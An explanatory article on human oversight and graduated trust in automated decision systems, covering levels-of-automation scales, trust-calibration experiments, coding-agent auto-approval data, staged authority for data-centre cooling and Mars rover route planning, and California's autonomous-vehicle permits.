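# Human oversight and graduated trust in automated decision systems

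## What it means to delegate control by degrees

An automated decision system is a machine or program that selects actions, makes plans or controls a process with some independence from a person. Examples include aircraft autopilots, programs that trade shares, and AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. The term "automation" is broader. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines it as any case in which a device or system independently accomplishes a function that a human used to carry out, so the term includes dishwashers.

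Delegation means giving an automated decision system the authority to decide or act in place of a person, within stated limits. Human oversight consists of the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop the system. Organisations usually widen a system's authority in steps rather than delegating a whole job at once, and they make each step conditional on evidence from the one before. This practice is called graduated trust.

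Suppose a wholesaler buys a purchasing program. At first the program reads the stock counts each night and prints a list of suggested orders, and the company's buyer types in the ones she agrees with. Some months later the company connects the program to its suppliers. Now the program fills in each order and the buyer presses a button to send it. Later still, the company lets the program send any order under $500 by itself and hold larger ones for the buyer. The forecasting software may be the same throughout. By the end most orders go out before anyone has read them, though the company never decided to hand over purchasing.

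### Scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the scale from which most later writers start. Their subject was remote-controlled vehicles and mechanical arms that work under the sea. Murky water and delayed signals made it hard to steer such an arm from the surface, and nobody could yet build a robot that handled one-off underwater jobs alone. The practical course was to give the computer part of the work, which raised the question of how much. In condensed form, and in the wording that later authors usually reprint, their ten levels are:

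1. The computer offers no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always reports to the person.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own rules call for a report.
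10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The levels measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern how far the computer narrows the choice, 5 and 6 concern permission, and 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. The largest practical jump is probably between 5 and 6, because if the buyer goes to lunch, the order goes out at level 6 but not at level 5.

The purchasing program starts at level 4, where it only suggests orders, and moves to level 5 when it can place an order once the buyer approves it. After that, its level depends on the size of the order. Orders above $500 stay at level 5, while smaller ones are at level 7 if the program sends the buyer a daily report and at level 8 if she has to check for herself. A level therefore describes a class of actions, and one machine may operate at several levels.

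Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. That same year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* by dividing a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function gets its own level, so a system can be highly automated in one and barely automated in another. They proposed choosing the levels by looking first at the effects on the people involved (their workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill), and then at the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision.

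On this finer scheme, the purchasing program's gathering and analysis were almost fully automatic from the first day, since it read the stock counts and worked out the demand. When the company connected it to the suppliers, the main change was in doing, because the program took over typing the orders. When the company introduced the spending limit, the level of deciding rose and doing stayed as it was. The single scale hides the early automation of gathering and analysis. A buyer who types every order by hand but takes the stock figures from the program already depends on it. If the count is wrong, her judgement about the order will be wrong too, however careful she is.

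Critics also object that any one-dimensional list implies that more automation means less human control, when both can increase together. Suppose the company adds a cap on total daily spending, a list of barred suppliers and a button that cancels any order within the hour. The program still places orders alone, but the buyer now has more say over what the company buys.

### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and bases its five levels on the roles a user can have. The paper illustrates how the levels differ using the same model, the same tools (a web browser, code execution and document writing) and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

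A user acting as an *operator* plans the research and calls on the agent for help, for instance to summarise a report or suggest search terms. A *collaborator* divides the work with the agent, edits its drafts freely and can take over any task at any moment. A *consultant* may be unable to take over; the agent plans and carries out most of the work, while the user comments, answers its questions and requests changes. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs permission for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Based on the products as of June 2025, Feng and colleagues classed Microsoft Copilot at the operator level and Devin, a software-engineering agent, at the approver level.

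They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends in part on an agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping for the user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A company can therefore limit both what a purchasing program can access (one supplier's catalogue, or the company bank account) and when it must stop and wait.

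| | Only suggests | Waits for approval | Acts alone under $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level on the ten-level scale | 4 | 5 | 7 or 8 below the limit, 5 above |
| Gathering and analysing | Program | Program | Program |
| Deciding | Buyer, from a recommendation | Program proposes, buyer approves | Program below the limit, as before above it |
| Doing | Buyer | Program | Program |
| User's role | Operator | Between operator and approver | Approver |

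The middle column fits awkwardly into the five roles. Feng and colleagues treat an agent that must consult its user before every action as having low autonomy, and they require approval before action as one of the controls at the operator level. But an operator also does the planning, and here the program plans the orders. The spending limit fits better, because the approver level calls for conditions that the user can set in advance, and a sum of money is a very clear condition.

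Feng and colleagues also make the larger claim that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. That seems right for the purchasing program, since the company could set the limit to zero without changing the forecasts. The two are harder to separate in a general-purpose agent. An approver-level agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. If it fails to recognise one, it will act alone where its designers meant it to stop, so its actual level of autonomy depends partly on how capable it is.

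### Where the supervisor stands

Supervision involves more than watching. Sheridan's account of the job, written for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), puts planning the automatic operation and programming the computer before monitoring. Once the system is running, a supervisor can be in one of three positions, which differ in what happens if she does nothing.

The supervisor of a purchasing program can approve each action before the program takes it. The program then cannot buy anything without approval, but an absent or overloaded supervisor delays orders and may lose the company a sale. Her work also grows with the number of actions. Approval gives protection only if she reads what she approves, and Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention.

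An operator can watch with the power to intervene, so that the action goes ahead unless she stops it. This works only if she can see the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs, which is impossible when a machine acts in milliseconds. Even with enough time, taking over can be difficult. In the late 1970s Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was developing a computer-assisted mechanical arm that could, for example, unscrew a nut and drop it in a box while the operator looked on. To take over, the operator pulled on a control arm or pressed a stop button. By then the mechanical arm had usually moved out of alignment with the control arm, and the operator had to correct the mismatch before working by hand again. Watching also leaves operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", as the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described in 1983.

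Alternatively, the buyer can review orders after the program has sent them, though whether she can still cancel one depends on the supplier. Reviewing afterwards works well for correcting the rule that produced a bad order, but poorly for preventing the order itself. The risk depends on how much the system can do between reviews, and a limit on each action does not cap that total. If a faulty forecast leads the program to place 100 orders a day at just under $500 each, all within its authority, it spends close to $250,000 in a five-day week before the buyer opens her Friday report.

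Most real arrangements combine the positions. The wholesaler's buyer approves large orders and reviews small ones. If the company has installed the cancel button, she can also intervene within an hour of each small order.

### Trust and reliance

How a supervisor uses the control her position gives her depends partly on how far she trusts the system. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. If the buyer could remove the uncertainty by checking every figure herself in a minute, she would have little need to trust the program, and if a wrong order cost nothing, it would hardly matter whether she trusted it.

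Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the system switched on or accepting its output. To distinguish it from trust, Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour so far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not rely on it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a buyer with 300 orders waiting may approve them all while doubting many of them. Her approval log would show that she relied on the program 300 times, but it would be weak evidence that she trusted it and even weaker evidence that the orders were sound.

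The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). They define *use* as a person's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. *Disuse* is relying on automation too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Neither misuse nor disuse implies bad intent, and both are matters of degree, since people can rely on one mode of a system and ignore another.

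According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers overlook how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 orders contain a serious error, and the purchasing program flags all 10 along with 2% of the sound orders. That produces about 200 false alarms, so only one flag in 21 points to a real error. The buyer will learn to dismiss the flags even though the program catches every serious error.

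Parasuraman and Riley add a fourth term, *abuse*, for designers and managers who automate functions without enough regard for the effect on the people who remain. The human job then becomes a by-product, made up of whatever the machine could not do. A manager who leaves one buyer to approve 300 orders a day has created the conditions for misuse before the buyer starts work, so it would be odd to blame the buyer alone for the failure.

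Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust." They say overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust may lead to disuse. Trust only partly determines how much people rely on a system, for the reasons already given. An overworked buyer, for example, can judge the program's reliability correctly and still rely on it too much.

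It is also not enough for trust to match capability on average. Lee and See add *resolution*, how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity*, how closely it follows particular functions and moments. Say the program gets 950 of 1,000 orders right. It is right on 98% of the 900 routine restocking orders, but on only 68% of the 100 orders for new products. A buyer who trusts it at 95% on every order matches the overall figure, but she is a little too wary of the routine orders and far too confident about the new products. Her trust also needs to vary over time, because a program that forecasts well in an ordinary month may do badly in the week a supplier changes its pack sizes.

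The $500 limit sorts orders only by price. This caps the loss on each order, but the program may be much less reliable on a $300 order for an untried product than on a $5,000 order for screws. To base the limit on the program's reliability instead, the company would need a separate record for each kind of order.

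## How individual trust in a machine grows, breaks and recovers

The wholesaler's buyer may trust the purchasing program a little more after a good order and much less after a bad one. Researchers mostly missed such changes because they measured trust only once, with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray at the University of Illinois instead asked people to rate their trust after every trial.

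### The pasteurisation plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Each participant ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heated a liquid to kill germs. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and the participant could leave each on automatic or control it by hand. Over three days, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gently while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

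The faulty pump did not stop. It delivered more or less than the operator had asked for, so that with a 20% fault a pump set to 50 would deliver about 40 or 60. The faults came in four average sizes (15%, 20%, 30% and 35%), which Lee and Moray coded as 1 to 4. They then fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts the equation to fighter pilots, reprint it as follows:

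trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1)
− 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.740 × 0.400 × fault(t−1)
+ 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.062 × 0.210 × performance(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Fault is the code from 1 to 4, or zero if the pump works. Performance is what the operator and the automation achieve together, as a percentage of the best possible result.

Trust has inertia because the 0.570 coefficient carries over 57% of the last rating, whatever happens next. A fault lowers trust by 0.74 for each step of its code, so the largest fault lowers it by 2.96 points at once. Inertia alone would carry 57% of that drop into the next trial, but the positive term for the previous trial's fault speeds up recovery by reducing this to 17%. Ten extra percentage points of performance add 0.62 to trust on the same trial, and the last term reduces how much of that gain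 carries over to the next.

Suppose the plant has run without faults at 80% of its best performance for long enough that trust has settled at 9.1. Then one pump develops the largest fault for a single trial, and performance falls to 70%. The old trust contributes 5.19, the fault subtracts 2.96, current performance adds 4.34 and the previous trial's performance subtracts 1.04, which leaves trust at 5.5. If the pump works on the next trial and performance returns to 80%, trust rises to 8.4, and the remaining gap to 9.1 then shrinks by 43% per trial. If the fault persists and performance stays at 70%, trust keeps falling towards 3.8, by less each trial.

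| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fault begins | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| One trial later | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Two trials later | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| Three trials later | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Four trials later | 9.0 | 4.0 |

Moray told Raeth and Reising that including data from two or three trials back had not improved the equation's fit. Older trials still matter, but only through their effect on the trust that followed.

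The equation's numbers are only rough. If performance stays above about 88%, the equation puts trust above 10, which is off the scale. The fault codes are also unevenly spaced, since the step from 1 to 2 covers five percentage points and the step from 2 to 3 covers ten. A bigger problem is that the equation predicts that trust will recover fully once the fault has passed. Lee and See report that trust did not fully recover in the experiment when the automation became reliable again. They suggest this is because an operator can only watch an automatic pump controller work while it is switched on. After switching to manual control, she gets no evidence that the automation has improved, and the equation has no term for whether she is watching it. The buyer would have the same problem if she went back to choosing and typing her own orders and stopped reading the program's suggestions.

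Trust depends on the kind of fault as well as its size. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. People can learn to correct for a constant error, as the buyer could if the program always ordered 10% too many screws. When one automatic controller failed, operators lost trust in it but not in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

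### Trust against self-confidence

Predicting when people will hand over control requires knowing their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine. In further experiments on the same plant, which Lee and Moray published in 1994, operators also rated their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. For example, an operator who rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 5 will probably leave the pump on automatic. Another operator with the same trust but a self-confidence of 9 will probably run it by hand. If a fault then cuts the first operator's trust to 4, she is likely to switch to manual control too.

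Lee's (1992) doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, used a time-series model to predict how much operators used three automatic controllers. The model combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's individual bias, such as a leaning towards manual control, and explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. Those figures are high for human behaviour, but because the model included individual bias, they are not due to trust and self-confidence alone. A follow-up experiment linked these biases to people's general attitudes to automation.

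Operators may also be slow to give up manual control when it is going badly. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) disturbed the operators' ability to run the plant by hand. Very few switched to automatic control, and they kept to manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, though they had no real alternative. Still, if reliance depended only on trust minus self-confidence, more people should have switched to automatic control as their own control failed, unless they stayed confident in themselves despite the failures.

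Lee and See describe an experiment in which the experimenters modelled automation on the participants' own behaviour, so that it performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one, because drivers who knew the streets had a good alternative to the aid. For the same reason, an experienced buyer may abandon a purchasing program after an error that a new colleague would tolerate.

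### Why errors weigh so heavily

Two faults in 50 trials are little evidence, so Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with many more failures. They showed 75 people a series of 150 pictures and then 40 pairs, each containing one picture from the series and one new one. For each pair, participants picked the picture they remembered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then marked their trust on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Failures changed trust more than successes did.

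A careful reasoner could do the same without being biased, because errors are more informative than successes when people expect a machine to be very reliable. Suppose the buyer thinks it equally likely that the purchasing program gets 99% of orders right or only 80%. A correct order is nearly as likely from the poor program as from the good one, so it raises the probability that she has the good one only from 50% to about 55%. An error is 20 times as likely from the poor program, so it cuts that probability from 50% to about 5%. She would then need about 14 correct orders to bring it back to 50%.

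In the same experiment, participants lost more trust in the aid after a wrong recommendation if their own final answer was also wrong. This is harder to defend, because the recommendation itself was no worse. They gained more trust after a correct recommendation if they had first picked the wrong picture, which seems more reasonable because the help was more useful to them.

High expectations also make errors damage trust more, because a person who expects perfection can tell from the first mistake that the machine is fallible, but not how fallible. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to help decide whether photographs of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students initially assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers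 had explained why the aid might err.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people will drop an algorithm even when it does better than they do. In some of their five studies, participants read the files of business school applicants and predicted how well each would do. In others, they estimated how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out, some made their own forecasts, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own, in a later round that counted for money. The human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the business school task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who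 had not, even when they had seen it beat the human.

The example of the 99% and 80% programs explains why an error should lower one's estimate of a machine, but it does not justify the participants' choice. That choice should have depended on whether the machine was still better than the alternative, and they had evidence that it was. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in people after the same mistake.

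Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, seem to contradict all this. In one of their experiments, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could revise the guess. Everyone got the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice, with 0 for ignoring it and 1 for adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 among those who believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who believed it came from people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 pounds and then received advice of 170 would end up at 159 in the algorithm group and 156 in the other group.

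The results are more compatible than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who had not seen the model perform were also more willing to choose it. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared algorithmic advice with advice from other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Even the average of 0.45 means that people gave their own first guess slightly more weight than the algorithm's advice. Finally, people who take advice can move their estimate partway toward it, which is impossible when they have to bet on one forecaster.

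Results also differ with experience. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, professionals who made forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This is what we would expect if reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence. Organisations that pick their most experienced people to supervise a machine may therefore be choosing those quickest to override it when it is right.

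### Repairing trust

Good performance rebuilds trust slowly, and only while people keep using or watching the machine. Early performance also has a lasting effect. Lee and See cite evidence that when automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust it less than its later performance warrants, and that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines. If the wholesaler introduces its program before the forecasts are accurate, the buyer may keep ignoring them long after they improve.

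Designers have tried to repair trust after a mistake by having the machine apologise, explain itself or promise to do better. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. Apologies and promises worked if the robot gave them when it next asked the person to follow it, but not if it gave them straight after the mistake. Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes. None fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials did worst.

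*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) says the field lacks a coherent theory, and that such a theory must account for factors including when trust is measured, the number of repairs and the person's workload. It is therefore too early to say whether apologies work.

Repairing trust may be harmful even when it succeeds. In the camouflage studies, explanations made students trust and use the aid more, even when this was unwarranted. An apology from the purchasing program would not change its forecasts. An explanation is more useful if the buyer learns from it when to expect errors, such as in the week a supplier changes its pack sizes, because she can then check those orders and leave the others alone.

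### Coding agents in daily use

These experiments lasted hours or days, and the participants had little to lose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what people do over months of real work. The company studied its own product, Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

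Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic counts a turn as the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or the user has interrupted it.

Automatic approval rises gradually, as one would expect if users came to trust the agent more as they learned what it can do. But Anthropic recorded users' reliance on the agent and did not ask how far they trusted it. Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the default, as Anthropic acknowledges, and others may have tired of approving each action by hand.

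One would not expect trust alone to increase interruptions. Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely has to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent while it works. Among the supervisor's three positions, she has moved from approving actions to watching with the power to intervene.

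This explanation accounts for both figures, but it does not show that experienced users watch more closely. The rate is per turn, and a turn without approval stops may last longer. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, 9% per turn would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than the newcomers' 5%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps uninterrupted. Users don't always interrupt because they have noticed a mistake. They stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to go on alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

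The figures could rise without anyone changing their behaviour if cautious users are more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people try the agent, of whom 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users give up, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%. The most experienced users are certainly unusual, because the chart covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged almost five a day. A comparison of users at different stages cannot separate changes in behaviour from departures, which would require following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

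A change in supervision is probably the best single explanation, because it predicts both increases and follows from how the product works. It is still unclear how much of the rise in automatic approval reflects trust and how much reflects which users kept using the product.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it sells the agent and used the findings to argue against rules that would make people approve every action. The counts may still be right, but outsiders would find them hard to check. Two outside studies from 2025, both cited by Anthropic, give a partial comparison. Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents, which fits the rise in automatic approval. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that the agents in use tended to be simple and to work under human supervision. Software may also be a favourable case,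 because a developer can run the code to see whether it works, while a lawyer may have to redo much of the research to check an agent's memo.

None of this settles whether users trust the agent too much or too little, or whether their approvals and interruptions catch errors. Anthropic leans towards the view that users trust it too little, arguing that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In ordinary use, the longest turn in a thousand lasted about 42 minutes. But Anthropic warns that the two figures measure different things, and METR's estimate is for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time, so a user who supervises the agent closely on such tasks is not being too cautious.

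## How organisations widen a system's authority in stages

Users of a coding agent can widen its authority whenever they like by changing a setting. Organisations that run industrial plants, vehicles or weapons more often follow a procedure in which someone has to approve each step. Aviation authorities, for example, let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest airport as the aircraft and the airline build up a good record. Procedures vary by industry, but many use some or all of five stages. The wholesaler could take its purchasing program through them as follows:

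| Stage | What the program does | Evidence the company collects | Harm still possible | Reasons to move it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Drafts orders that the buyer does not see | How the drafts compare with her own orders | Almost none, unless the company misreads the results | None, but poor drafts keep it here |
| Advice | Suggests orders | Which suggestions she follows and how they turn out | She follows a bad suggestion | A run of bad suggestions |
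| Action after approval | Sends each order once she approves it | Orders she refuses or corrects | She approves a bad order | A costly error, or signs that she has stopped reading |
| Action with sampled checks | Sends orders, some of which she checks | Error rate in the sample | Bad orders outside the sample go through | Too many errors in the sample, or one very costly one |
| Independent action within limits | Sends any order below set limits | Audits, stock levels and complaints | Losses up to the limits before anyone notices | A breach of the limits, a costly error or a major change in the program's work |

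In shadow mode, a system runs on real cases but its decisions do not take effect. When a company tests a stock-ordering program this way, the buyer's orders are a good standard of comparison because the program has not influenced them. But if the program drafts an order for 400 boxes of screws, the buyer orders 250, and they sell out, the company learns that 250 was too few but not whether 400 would have been too many. Shadow mode is even less informative when other people would react to what the system does. A car in shadow mode can record that it would have braked, but not how the driver behind would have responded.

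Once the buyer sees a suggestion before she orders, her agreement is weaker evidence, because the suggestion may have swayed her. Her approvals at the next stage are weak evidence too if she has stopped reading the orders.

Sampled checks find repeated faults more easily than rare ones. If a buyer checks a random tenth of the system's orders, a single bad order has a 90% chance of going unchecked, while a fault that spoils 30 orders has only about a 4% chance of escaping the sample. How many clean checks should justify widening the system's authority depends on how rare and how costly the errors are.

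The buyer can reasonably decide by herself to start reading the program's suggestions, since she still places every order. Each later promotion puts more of the company's money at risk with less review, so the decision should go to someone who answers for the losses, such as the head of purchasing or, for the last step, the finance director. That person should consult the buyer, who knows most about the program's mistakes, but should remember that she has a reason to favour promotion, because it would leave her with fewer than the 300 orders she now has to approve.

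Demoting the program needs less deliberation than promoting it, because a mistaken demotion takes up some of the buyer's time, while a mistaken promotion can leave the company with a warehouse full of the wrong screws. The company can therefore let a fixed rule demote the program at once and leave every promotion to a person. However, demotion works only if someone can take the work back, and a buyer cannot start reading 300 orders a day overnight if the program has been sending them by itself.

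### Data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, an AI company Google had acquired, built a system that recommended settings for the fans, ventilation and other equipment that cool the servers in Google's data centres. Data-centre managers decided whether to apply the recommendations. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that this cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40%, the same figure DeepMind had announced for the cooling bill.

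By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then chooses the actions that use the least energy within the safety constraints.

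Google got the idea of handing over control from its operators' workload. The operators had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao do not mention any level of accuracy that the recommendations had to reach before Google handed over control. Google may have applied such a test without publishing it, but the effort of carrying out a system's advice is not by itself a reason to trust the system more.

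Gamble and Gao describe the limits on the system in more detail. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the action it chooses from the rest against constraints that the operators wrote, and a separate control system at the data centre checks that action again. If the AI still violates a constraint, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the ordinary on-site rules then take over. This makes it practical to withdraw the system's authority, because nobody has to start running the cooling by hand.

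Google also confined the system to a narrow range of operation, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. The difference between this 30% and the earlier 40% does not show how much the caution reduced savings, because the figures may come from different measures and different data centres. The companies themselves supplied all of these figures.

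The limits mattered partly because the system kept finding new ways to save energy. One operator was surprised when it learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual. He could not have judged from its earlier recommendations whether that was safe, but a limit on water temperature applies to new actions as well as familiar ones.

### AI-planned drives on Mars

A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so nobody can watch the rover and step in when it goes wrong. For 28 years, human drivers have planned each route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the plan to the rover. According to NASA, its Perseverance rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another world on 8 and 10 December 2025.

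The planner was Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It used orbital images and terrain slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, revised it and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.

Before sending the plan, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its commands through a virtual replica of the rover, modelling more than 500,000 variables, to make sure they were compatible with the flight software and to predict the rover's path and the hazards it would meet. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Part of it ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly,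 so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, with an older onboard system helping it steer around obstacles between waypoints.

These drives were at the stage where a system's plan is carried out only after people approve it. The reviewers were useful partly because they had photographs that the model did not, and a simulation can miss a hazard that isn't on its map. NASA says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but that describes Claude's draft better than the route the rover followed.

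The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. They could save more time by reviewing less, but two drives totalling 456 metres are too little evidence to justify that. A drive can strand a rover permanently even when people plan all the routes, as happened when Spirit got stuck in a sand trap in 2009.

### California's permits

Carmakers need approval from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put automated vehicles on the state's public roads. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect later, including the emergency-response provisions, which Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles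 autonomous vehicle regulations* lists as in force from 1 July.

Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer starts with a test driver who must be able to take over immediately. The driver needs a good driving record and training that matches their experience and the maturity of the technology. A manufacturer of ordinary cars can apply to test without a driver after 50,000 miles in autonomous mode. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver, before the manufacturer can apply to deploy driverless cars. For heavy trucks the minimum is 500,000 miles at each stage. The miles must cover the conditions in which the manufacturer intends to use the vehicle (its "operational design domain"), so a car that has driven only on quiet suburban roads does not qualify for motorways.

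Fifty thousand miles of testing is too little to measure how often a vehicle would cause a death. To get a permit, the manufacturer must also submit reports of events such as collisions and hard braking, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV then decides whether the testing is convincing. The law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves officials considerable discretion. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

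A deployment permit covers only the conditions that the DMV approved. The manufacturer needs fresh approval to:

- change the vehicle's level of automation;
- use a new type of road;
- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour;
- operate in a new area;
- remove a restriction, such as one on bad weather;
- add a new make or model;
- change the days or hours of operation.

For ordinary cars, each such application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 miles of testing. The list does not include new versions of the driving software, although a new version could change how the car behaves on every road it already uses.

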